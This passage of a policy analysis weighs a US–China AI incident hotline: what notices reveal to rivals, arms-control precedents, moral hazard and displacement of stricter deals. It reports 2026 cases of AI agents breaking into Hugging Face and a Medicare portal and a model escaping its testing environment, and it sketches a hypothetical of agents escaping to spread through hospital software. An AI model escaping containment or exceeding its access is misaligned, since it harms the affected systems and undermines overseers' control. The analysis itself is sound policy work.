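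The running example assumed that the other side believes half of the messages it reads. With a text line and the low detection rate that the events of 2026 suggest, warnings and questions together helped in about 7 crises out of 100. If senders added evidence and costly acts, and the other side therefore believed nine in ten, the figure would be

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9) × 100 = 13

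If the message came without evidence and only one reader in ten believed it, the figure would fall to between 1 and 2. The inputs are still guesses, but the gap between 13 and 2 depends on whether the sender is willing to share evidence it would normally keep secret.

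## What would a warning reveal to a rival?

Evidence that makes an accident claim easier to believe can also be useful to a rival. Critics who expect a hotline to do harm point out that an honest report of an AI accident could show a competitor what an unreleased model can do, where the developer's safeguards failed, how long the staff took to notice and which computer systems are easy to attack. A government that sends a question instead of a warning also gives away information, because the other side learns what that government can detect.

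Revealing information to a rival was less of a concern on the Washington–Moscow line. President Johnson's message about the USS Liberty in 1967 revealed almost nothing, because Soviet forces were already following the fleet. After an AI accident, many of the important facts are inside a company's computers, where the other government can't see them.

### A sample notification

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from the isolated computers where the company tests them and spread through a scheduling program that hospitals use in both the United States and China. Washington then sends Beijing a notification with six fields, like the imaginary one in the table.

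| Field | Sample entry | What Chinese defenders gain | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents escaped on 4 March at 02:10 GMT; company noticed on 6 March at 09:40 | They know which days' logs to search | The company took more than two days to notice |
| Type of system | About 200 agents running on an unreleased model | They can expect an intruder that changes its methods when blocked | The model can run 200 agents without supervision |
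| Affected targets | Scheduling program at 40 hospitals in China and 15 in the United States | They can warn the right hospitals | A list of weak points, and a hint of how much Washington can see in Chinese networks |
| Cause | A flaw in the program that controls the test computers' internet access | Chinese developers who use the program can repair it | A possible way into the company's test computers |
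| Containment | Company has stopped its own copies; up to 12 agents still running on outside servers | They know the danger continues | The limits of the company's control, and a chance to capture and study a running agent |
| Indicators for defenders | Addresses the agents use, stolen account names, method of entry, how to block it | They can shut the agents out | A working attack on any hospital that has not installed the repair |

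Chinese defenders need the indicators most urgently, and sharing them would reveal less than it might seem to. The agents left their addresses and the stolen account names in the hospitals' logs, so Washington would mostly be telling Beijing where to look. The method of entry is more sensitive. If the agents found a flaw that was not publicly known, anyone who read the notice could use it against American hospitals that had not yet patched it. An American intelligence agency might also have known of the flaw and wanted to keep it for its own operations.

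Knowing the cause of the escape is much less useful in an emergency. A technician in a Shanghai hospital can remove the agents without knowing how they got out of a laboratory in California, but that information would help a spy trying to get into the laboratory. Other developers could learn from the mistake just as well a month later, once the company had repaired the fault.

Washington could make some of the other fields in the warning safer with small changes. It could include the time of the escape, which defenders need, and omit the time the company noticed, which would mainly help a competitor. Whether to name the 15 American hospitals is a harder choice. Naming them would show others where to attack, but damage to the sender's own side is some of the best evidence that nobody planned the intrusion. Washington could give the number without the names, though Beijing would then have to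 take the number on trust.

When a model is stolen, the fact of the theft may be the most valuable thing a warning reveals. Karson and Koh want their channel to cover the theft of model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. If Washington reported that criminals had stolen the weights of a leading American model, Chinese intelligence would know there was a copy worth finding, even if the notice contained little else. Washington would lose little if copies were already all over the internet, as in Karson and Koh's example, but it would lose a lot if one gang had the only stolen copy, and in that case it would probably keep quiet.

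### Why enough detail to reassure may be too much

States spend enormous sums on weapons, although an agreement to limit them would often leave both sides better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could prove it was keeping its word by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare. The paper's explanation is that inspections also reveal military weaknesses. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it.

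An agreement that depends on inspections has to let the inspecting side see enough to make cheating unprofitable. But it must not show that side so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If t is the chance of detecting a violation, an agreement is possible only if

lowest t that deters cheating ≤ highest t that is safe for the inspected state

Suppose inspectors need an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to give them a 60 per cent chance. Then the two sides won't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one. If spies and satellites already provide an 80 per cent chance, they don't need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why, between the world wars, the great powers had most success in limiting their largest warships, which spies could watch.

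In their account, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. A hotline could run into the same problem, because a government that withholds the records of an AI accident to protect unrelated secrets could look guilty.

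Convincing a rival conflicts more with keeping secrets when other secrets are "colocated", as Coe and Vaynman put it, with the thing the rival wants to check. Plants that make nuclear material are large and few, so inspecting them exposes little else. Checking that nobody is turning the material into bombs could mean visiting many military bases. In the sample notification, the addresses and account names are in Chinese hospitals, where China could check them. But the evidence of what caused the escape is in the company's records, alongside its unreleased models and security arrangements, so an account detailed enough to convince a sceptic might expose much more than the accident.

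A hotline requires less proof than an arms treaty, because the receiver only has to be confident enough not to retaliate. In the earlier example of an intrusion with a 30 per cent chance of being an attack, the victim held back if it could lower that chance below 20 per cent. To do so, it needs evidence that every innocent sender would supply and at least 42 per cent of attackers would withhold. If relations are so bad that the victim starts at 50 per cent, at least 75 per cent of attackers would have to withhold it. So a government needs to share more when relations are tense, which is also when its secrets would be most dangerous in the rival's hands.

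Matching logs, which would be easy to share, would show whose agents they were but not that nobody had sent them. The best proof that nobody had sent them would be the company's internal records, such as its instructions to the agents, the log of the escape and the staff's alarmed messages to each other. These are among the records that the company and the American government would least like a Chinese official to read.

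In the running example, warnings and questions helped in 13 of 100 crises when senders included evidence, and in about 7 when they didn't. But the figure of 13 is right only if governments would be just as willing to communicate when evidence was required. Suppose the requirement made them half as willing, both to send warnings and to answer questions truthfully.

(0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9) × 100 = 6.5

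The hotline would then do slightly worse than one that carried unsupported claims. On these figures, asking for evidence is worthwhile as long as it deters fewer than 44 per cent of the governments that would otherwise communicate. This is a reason to ask only for evidence that innocent senders can safely give.

### Asking gives something away too

Suppose Beijing finds an intruder in a government network and asks Washington whether it is American, with a list of addresses and times. If the intruder is an escaped AI agent, Washington can search its companies' records. If it is an American espionage operation, Washington learns that China has discovered it and which traces gave it away. The spies can then change their methods, and Beijing loses the chance to watch them undetected.

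A government may be even more reluctant to ask about something it learned by spying. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations of international rules, but hold back because doing so would expose their sources and methods. Its cases concern nuclear weapons, but the argument applies fairly well to Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system in a third country's laboratory. If Beijing knew of the danger from an informant in the laboratory, it could lose the informant by calling Washington.

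Carnegie and Carson propose giving sensitive information to an international organisation that can analyse it and act on it without passing it around. They found that when governments strengthened the ability of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to protect intelligence, member states shared more of it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities. A hotline has no such intermediary, so the question goes straight to the government with the strongest interest in finding out how the sender knows. An AI version of the agency would be much more ambitious than a hotline, and the White House opposes moves towards global governance of AI.

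The fear of exposing sources is strongest when an intrusion is quiet. A government whose hospitals have stopped working reveals very little by asking who is responsible, because the damage is public. Asking about a quiet intrusion like the Medicare breach would reveal more. Governments would probably use a hotline to ask about the more destructive incidents, but not about many of the others.

### The argument in 2026

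The day after the White House announced the AI incident channel, Donald Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. He was talking about cooperation on the technology and its rules, and he evidently saw no conflict with the channel he had just agreed to. But his remarks would give an American duty officer good reason to hesitate before telling Beijing that a runaway model is an unreleased one.

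Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI. According to VOA, Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

In an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote that Beijing hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires. It appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks it may treat AI the same way. Beijing can therefore justify secrecy by saying it is behind, just as Washington can by saying it is ahead.

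Critics have a better argument than Trump's. The known incidents of 2026 mostly involved American companies, so a formally reciprocal channel might at first carry information mainly from Washington to Beijing. How much Beijing learned would depend on the threshold for a call. If the United States had reported only accidents that reached Chinese networks, it would have had little to say about the attack on Hugging Face. If it reported every serious break-in by an AI agent, Beijing would get a running record of American laboratories' failures.

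Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. It is fairly easy to keep a notice from the press and criminals, but much harder to keep it from the receiving government's own spies and companies. CAISI, which would help handle the notices in Washington, also works with the leading American developers. On the Chinese side, Karson and Koh note that the Cyberspace Administration is both a state and a Communist Party body, and recommend that it take part only as a state body. That would settle its formal role, but the same people would probably read the messages.

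A promise not to exploit the notices would be hard to enforce. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal business secrets for their companies' commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge what an intrusion was for.

Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Only two topics passed 50 per cent feasibility with the former officials, and one was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open source software, which anyone may copy and use. The sample is tiny and comes from one diplomat's circle, but the result makes sense, because a hole in software that both countries use threatens both, and neither loses much by helping the other close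 it. The scheduling program in the sample notification is a similar case.

### The missile notices of 1988

The standard reply to the worry about secrets is to send very little, in a fixed format. Under the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches* (1988), the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. A notice contains

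- the planned date, 
- the area of the launch, and
- the area where the warheads will come down.

The notice does not include the type of missile or the purpose of the test. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice doesn't reveal the submarine's position. The sender also decides the size of the impact area, and doesn't have to send a new message if the launch slips by up to four days or never happens.

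Another advantage of a fixed format is that if every notice leaves out the type of missile, the other side learns nothing from its absence. A diplomat who chose the details case by case would reveal something whenever he was vague.

Washington and Moscow later tried to share more. The START I treaty of 1991 required them to name the type of missile and to let the other side receive telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends back in flight. In 2000 they agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 American and 19 Russian staff would exchange data from their early-warning systems, and to give notice of many more kinds of launch. Neither plan came into operation. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests.

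That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is mixed. They attribute the joint centre's failure to disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes, and do not say that either side feared for its secrets. The telemetry exchange revealed far more than the 1988 notices did, and it lasted until December 2009. Governments can share a great deal when a treaty gives them something valuable in return, but an AI incident channel without any limits attached would give them less reason to share.

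Some governments have objected even to very short notices. According to Alberque and colleagues, China has resisted a formal launch notification agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. A government that knows the date and place of a test can send ships and aircraft to watch it. Yet China made such an agreement with Russia in 2009, and in 2024 it told several countries, including the United States, before it fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. China may therefore be more willing to give AI notices case by case than to commit to giving them.

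The format of missile launch notices doesn't transfer directly to accidents, because nobody can announce an accident 24 hours ahead. A government that receives a launch notice can also check it by watching where the missile goes. The closest AI equivalent would be a notice of a planned test. Before letting AI agents practise hacking, a government could share the dates and the internet addresses the agents would use, so that a foreign victim of an escape would know whom to ask. But agents that got hold of outside servers could attack from other addresses, and foreign spies could use the notice to learn when to watch the laboratory.

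An older practice is more useful for accidents themselves. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies gave three to five days' warning of dangerous activities at sea. They gave the dates and the area to avoid, but didn't have to say whether the danger was a missile or something else. A minimal AI notice could likewise list the networks at risk and the steps for blocking the intruder, but leave out the type of system and the cause. Hospitals would get most of the protection that the full version offers, but Beijing would still have no way to tell whether the intrusion was deliberate.

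### Sending the details in stages

Karson and Koh propose three tiers that would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates. They suggest borrowing from templates such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, and they want the channel to give neither side an advantage. Tiers could also set how much each message contains. Indicators for defenders would go out within the hour, the state of containment the next day, and the cause only after the company had repaired the fault.

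Withholding the most dangerous details until the repair is in place works well for security, because they are then much less useful to an attacker. Computer security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately to a software company and publish it after the company has fixed it. But the evidence that the incident was an accident then arrives last, after the victim has spent several days deciding whether it is under attack. That delay is tolerable for most computer intrusions, but not for a drone swarm in the South China Sea.

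Tiers could also grow over the years. Kimmel recommends starting with information sharing that requires little from either side and building up to closer technical and political cooperation. This would let each side see whether the other misuses what it receives before sharing more, but only if enough incidents occur.

### What companies publish anyway

A notice can reveal only what the rival would not otherwise learn, and American companies publish a lot after an incident. By the end of August 2026, public reports on the Hugging Face attack covered much of what the sample notification contains, including the company's slowness, which might be the detail a competitor would most welcome. If Washington had notified Beijing as soon as OpenAI realised what had happened, Beijing would have learned of the attack one day before the newspapers reported it.

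The gap can be much longer, as Anthropic's late disclosure suggests, and a useful warning has to arrive before the public account and probably before the repair. Companies also choose what to publish and can leave out flaws they have not fixed. The reply therefore answers most of the worry about embarrassment and capability, but much less of the worry about unrepaired weaknesses. Sending the cause later addresses that worry better.

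Coe and Vaynman observe that monitoring does a state less harm if a free press already reports on its affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites. Several of China's leading AI companies publish no safety evaluations, and its government discloses less about Chinese failures than American newspapers report about American ones. An honest Chinese notification would therefore probably give Washington more new information than an American one would give Beijing. Trump worries about what the leader in AI would give away, but on this argument Beijing would lose more by being honest.

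## Would a hotline encourage risks or displace stricter agreements?

Critics worry that using a hotline could leak secrets, but they also expect harm from one that is never used. Governments might take more risks because they expect the hotline to help them contain a crisis, which is a form of moral hazard. Politicians might also settle for a hotline instead of working on agreements that would put real limits on dangerous AI.

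### Seatbelts for speeders

The best-known version of the moral hazard argument is about American ships and aircraft near China. According to Freeman and McFarland, experts say Beijing thinks that crisis lines and codes of conduct legitimise the American military operations it wants to stop, and embolden the Americans to take bigger risks, like "seatbelts for speeders". It does not regard them as tools for calming a crisis.

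One complaint is that if Beijing signs a procedure for handling collisions with American ships, it may find it harder to argue that the ships should not be there at all. That would weaken China's diplomatic position but would not cause any collisions. The other complaint, moral hazard, is that a hotline would cause more crises, which is true only if American commanders sail closer, or more often, because they have it.

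The evidence that a hotline encourages risk-taking is weak. American surveillance flights near China began long before the defence line existed, and the EP-3 collision happened in 2001, seven years before the two sides agreed on the link. Beijing's suspension of the military hotline from August 2022 to November 2023 also provided a rough natural experiment. If the line had been emboldening the Americans, they should have become more careful without it, yet their warships kept sailing through the Taiwan Strait. Fifteen months is a short test, and commanders may have expected the line to come back, so this doesn't rule out a small effect.

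The argument is also convenient for Beijing. If American officers fear that nobody will answer, they have a reason to keep their distance, so a government that wants them further away gains something by not answering. Freeman and McFarland rely here on experts' readings of Chinese policy and quote no Chinese official making the complaint.

Beijing would rather discuss root causes, such as Washington's attitude to China's political system, and China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has made a similar argument about AI. In a post before the September talks, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), CCTV wrote that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and that if Washington wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they bind its own companies. The Center, an American think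 tank, suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors.

This argument has a fair amount of merit, since American companies' models caused most of the known incidents of 2026. The Center replies that the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But audits that are not required until 2028 give Chinese officials little proof in 2026.

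Starting from root causes is difficult because neither government is likely to give way on them soon. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan notes. Freeman and McFarland report that American officials who followed the events around Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan said much the same about that crisis.

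They described it as "watching two trains on a collision path", with each government sure it was within its rights. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Washington should try to slow the trains down, and a hotline could help with that while the argument over causes goes on.

### Would anyone deploy AI sooner?

Applied to AI, the argument is that a hotline would lead companies and armed forces to deploy systems sooner. If a system might malfunction in a way that looks like an attack, fear of a rival's reaction is one reason to keep testing it. A hotline would weaken that reason by making an accident seem easier to explain.

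A hotline could encourage risks only if fear of being misread had been holding someone back. Decision-makers would also have to believe the line would work and care about the damage it is meant to prevent.

An example with assumed figures shows how much depends on these conditions. A navy is deciding whether to station an AI-controlled drone swarm near a rival's coast. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the swarm malfunctions and appears to attack, and the rival would retaliate in 40 per cent of those cases. If retaliation would cost the navy's country 600 units, the expected loss is

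0.05 × 0.40 × 600 = 12

and the navy deploys the swarm only if it is worth more than 12. Now the governments open a hotline, and the navy believes that this cuts the chance of retaliation to 30 per cent. The expected loss seems to fall to 9. In fact the line is less useful than the navy thinks, and the chance falls only to 38 per cent, so the true figure is 11.4.

| Value of the swarm to the navy | Without a hotline | With a hotline | True expected loss |
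|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stays in port | Stays in port | 0 in both cases |
| 10 | Stays in port | Goes to sea | Rises from 0 to 11.4 |
| 50 | Goes to sea | Goes to sea | Falls from 12 to 11.4 |

The hotline changes the decision only for swarms worth between 9 and 12. Each of those extra deployments adds 11.4 to the expected loss, while the hotline reduces the expected loss by only 0.6 on each deployment that would have happened anyway. One extra deployment for every 19 others is therefore enough to cancel the benefit. If the hotline worked as well as the navy believed, it would take one extra deployment for every three others. So moral hazard is most dangerous when leaders overrate the hotline.

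Even if a navy is right that a hotline reduces its risk, acting on that belief can leave the rival worse off. If the hotline really cuts the expected loss to 9, a navy that values sending the swarm at 10 gains by sending it. The rival then has a swarm off its coast that might start a fight, and gets nothing in return. Similarly, seatbelts protect drivers but can endanger pedestrians if drivers go faster because of them. This risk to the rival seems to be the soundest part of the Chinese complaint.

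It is unclear whether leaders would overrate an AI hotline. An officer who knows that Beijing has answered about one crisis call in five has little reason to count on an answer to the next. A politician who has just announced the line at a summit may be more hopeful. Critics who say the line would be useless but would still encourage risks must explain why anyone would rely on it.

The argument is weaker for companies than for armed forces. A war would hurt an AI company, but its decisions about when to train or release a model depend much more on competitors, customers and regulators. A hotline would affect the company mainly through its government, which might restrain it less if officials could explain its accidents to other governments.

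Events so far suggest that companies do not need a hotline to take risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal months before Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel. The company became more cautious in the week of the September summit. Prescott (2026) recounts in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that it announced it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, because one of them had escaped from its testing environment. The channel does not work yet, so it has had little chance to make anyone careless.

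The Cold War doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan after the hotline was installed, but it had also invaded Hungary in 1956, before the hotline existed. The most dangerous crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came before the hotline, but the Cuban crisis had probably made Washington and Moscow more careful by the time they installed it.

Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each claim. A hotline has a similar deterrent, because the government that uses it has to admit an embarrassing failure to its rival and may reveal secrets in doing so. Governments therefore still have a reason to prevent accidents, even when the explanation works. Karson and Koh would weaken that deterrent by keeping blame off their channel. They have a good reason, since an accusation could stop the exchange of technical facts, but the governments should then settle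 blame and compensation elsewhere. Otherwise a careless developer's government could notify its rival and treat the matter as closed.

### Why a small agreement might crowd out a larger one

Confidence-building measures were fashionable after the Cold War, but Desjardins (1996) warned in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that their supporters had oversold them. She argued that such measures take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between rival states, and can fail just as easily, but produce far fewer substantial results. According to a note in Fisher (1998), *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, she also complained that specialists applied the term to too many of the things states do.

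If negotiators have little time, her argument becomes a reason to think a hotline would displace stricter agreements. Treasury Secretary Bessent deals with China on tariffs and chips as well as AI, and if he spends a month on the wording of an incident form, he has less time to work on limits for dangerous models. The September agreement can't have taken much time, though, because American officials proposed the mechanism to Vice Premier He Lifeng only days before the summit. Prescott thinks it may be no more than a promise by Bessent and He to pick up their phones in a crisis. Officials would spend more time later, when they have to agree on thresholds and operators.

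A hotline might also reassure people who are worried about AI so much that they press their representatives less for laws. The commentators in September were not reassured. Prescott accused Trump, Xi and the industry of choosing "ceremony over action", and the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026) reported that calls for a meaningful framework on AI "fell on deaf ears". Ordinary voters may have paid less attention to the details.

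The other mechanism, for which there is better evidence, is that a hotline gives leaders a success to announce. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three "most important achievements". When Fox News pressed David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, on what the September summit had achieved, he said that in some ways the best thing was "to continue the conversation", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Big Xi Meeting Produces Single Laughable Takeaway*. Leaders who can present talks as an achievement are under less pressure to reach a stricter agreement.

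### Haydn instead of Mahler

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure the depth of a treaty by how much states must change their behaviour to keep it, compared with having no treaty. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

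They compare this to a school board member who cuts the music budget and then counts mistakes at concerts. The orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. States likewise choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid those they would be tempted to break.

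In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains even more by cheating while the other keeps its word. To deter cheating, each threatens to stop cooperating for a number of periods. Two periods are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation forever could support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

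By this measure the AI incident channel is very shallow. If an AI system were about to cause a war, the two governments would probably try to contact each other even without the channel. As Lonergan notes, it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. An agreement to slow that development would be deep, because a country that secretly broke it could pull ahead. Each side would need to be able to detect and punish cheating, and neither has shown how it would do so.

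This is a different explanation from displacement. If deep agreements are rare because they are hard to enforce, cancelling the hotline would not produce one. Downs and colleagues say nothing is wrong with a shallow agreement in itself, but they object to drawing lessons from it. If the two governments sent each other every notice they promised for five years, officials could point to that perfect record and say that voluntary cooperation on AI works, even though the hotline had never required either government to do anything difficult. That is probably the most realistic way a working hotline could weaken the case for stricter rules.

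### What followed earlier agreements

During the Cold War, modest agreements such as the hotline evidently did not use up governments' willingness to negotiate larger ones. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. On 5 August they joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They agreed on measures to deal with nuclear accidents in September 1971, and in May 1972 they signed their first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defences.

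The small agreements did not necessarily cause the large ones either. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and President Kennedy announced a new round in Moscow ten days before the hotline agreement. The accident measures came out of the same negotiations as the missile limits, which had started in 1969. In both periods the two governments wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war, which can explain both the small agreements and the large ones. They may have signed the small ones first only because something like a hotline agreement is easier to draft.

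The sequence also doesn't show whether the treaties would have been stricter without the smaller steps. The test ban is a better example of possible displacement than the hotline. Kennedy had wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the two sides could not agree on inspections for underground ones, so they left those out. Once the radioactive fallout had stopped, much of the public pressure faded, and both countries tested underground for decades. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. Still, more pressure might not have resolved the dispute over inspections.

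In Europe, confidence-building measures grew stricter over time. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, traces them from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which states could invite foreign observers to their military exercises. A later accord in Stockholm made inspections compulsory and added an annual calendar of military activities. In 1990 the states agreed to exchange detailed information on their forces, weapons programmes and budgets, and in 1992 to demonstrate new types of weapons to one another. This is a good example of a small step leading to larger ones, but it took 17 years, and the Cold War ended during that time.

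The United States and China have a less encouraging record. They have set up several crisis lines since 1998 but have signed no treaty with each other that limits their weapons. China wants to catch up in nuclear weapons, which gives it a reason to avoid limits with or without a hotline, so this record alone doesn't show that the hotlines displaced a treaty.

Chinese officials and advisers may also draw a different lesson from the Soviet example. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the writer told a counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but Americans who present a hotline as the first step towards arms control might make it less attractive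 to Beijing.

### Who wanted more in 2026

In September 2026 some people wanted the two governments to go much further than a hotline. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate the speed of AI development. The Center for American Progress wanted the talks to take this up. It proposed that the two sides

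- set up an "AI red phone",
- define the kind of threat that would require slowing down,
- arrange regular meetings on pacing,
- declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public, and
- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on the danger of losing control.

The red phone came first on the list, so the Center evidently did not expect it to hinder the other measures. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also proposed a hotline alongside stricter measures, including red lines around nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wanted to ban AI from attacking such systems or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons.

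The summit produced an agreement to set up the channel and keep talking, but nothing on pacing. The channel may have displaced stricter agreements by letting the leaders pick the easiest item and leave the others. Or neither leader may have wanted the others anyway. Their officials' statements help distinguish between these explanations.

| 2026 | Speaker | Position | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
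| 8 September | Bessent | No pause in AI development | "the Chinese won't pause" |
| 22 September | Trump, at the United Nations | No "globalist scheme" to control AI | Called worries about AI a hoax, like those about climate change |
| After the September summit | Trump | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | Said that China took the same position |
| 19 November | Trump, in Shenzhen | No global rules | They could stifle AI |

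The September statements come from the Center's report and from Prescott, and the November one from EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nobody in the table mentions the channel as a reason. Bessent had also rejected a pause more than a week before American officials proposed the channel to He Lifeng, so the proposal can't explain his position. He may have been counting on the talks planned since May, but he talked about competition. Trump spoke at the United Nations after the proposal, so the timing doesn't rule out that it influenced him. But he dismissed the danger itself, which would be surprising from someone who thought a hotline had dealt with it.

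Beijing's position is less clear. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination on AI safety. He seems more open to rules than to slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that China is less keen on pacing, which it thinks others could use to hamper its AI industry. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly says in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that China suspects American talk of safety is meant to lock it into second place, and that Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks.

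Bresnick thinks binding rules for both countries are unachievable for now, and that the best available result is for each side to understand the other's position. Chris McGuire similarly told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. If they are right, there was little prospect of a stricter agreement for the hotline to displace.

Others who favour talks had modest aims from the start. In May, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejected any deal that loosened US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He thought a grand bargain to ease the competition was neither realistic nor desirable, and wanted the two sides to discuss how to test models for extreme risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted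 the talks to lay the groundwork for a common understanding without negotiating specific outcomes. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommended "AI safety in parallel", which is more modest than a joint agreement.

In Singer's account of the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The meeting made no meaningful progress, and the two governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for about two years. They had no AI hotline to reassure them in that time, yet they still did not agree on limits for AI development. The one notable result was a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

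### Humans and military decisions

Two months after the September summit, the governments seemed to go a little further, reportedly reaching an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. Bessent told CNBC that this understanding was among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is right, the channel did not stop the two leaders from agreeing on something that sounds stricter.

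It offers little to rely on, however, because neither government put it in a written statement after the talks and Bessent's descriptions differ. He spoke at first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out a great deal, perhaps including a single drone firing at a boat. Jiang had asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because two countries can use the same words while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

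It is probably a shallow agreement too. No commander in 2026 is likely to let software start a major operation on its own, so a promise not to do so requires almost nothing. That could change as AI systems get faster and armed forces feel that waiting for a person puts them at a disadvantage. Keeping the promise might then require a real sacrifice, and each side would need some way to check that the other was complying.

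If both sides kept to it, the understanding would also reduce the moral hazard of a hotline, at least for armed forces. A navy that must have a person approve an attack can't use the hotline as an excuse for removing that person. But Bessent made clear that the understanding doesn't limit competition, saying in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The understanding covers how armed forces use AI, and does nothing to slow the development that worries the open letter's signatories.

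### How likely was a stricter agreement?

The harm from displacement depends on how likely a stricter agreement would have been without a hotline. In the running example, a text line that carries warnings and questions helps in about 7 crises out of 100. Suppose a strict agreement on AI development would prevent 50 of those 100 crises. If the chance of reaching one is only 5 per cent, it would prevent 2.5 crises on average.

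The hotline would then do more good than harm even if it eliminated that chance. But if the chance were 40 per cent and the hotline halved it, the lost chance would mean 10 more crises in 100, which is more than the hotline would prevent.

People who think a strict agreement is within reach have the most to fear from a hotline, and people like McGuire have very little. The Center for American Progress saw an opening for talks on pacing but asked for the hotline anyway. It noted that Bessent had ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one, and suggested that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. A working hotline would be some evidence of Chinese cooperation, though not evidence that China would slow down.

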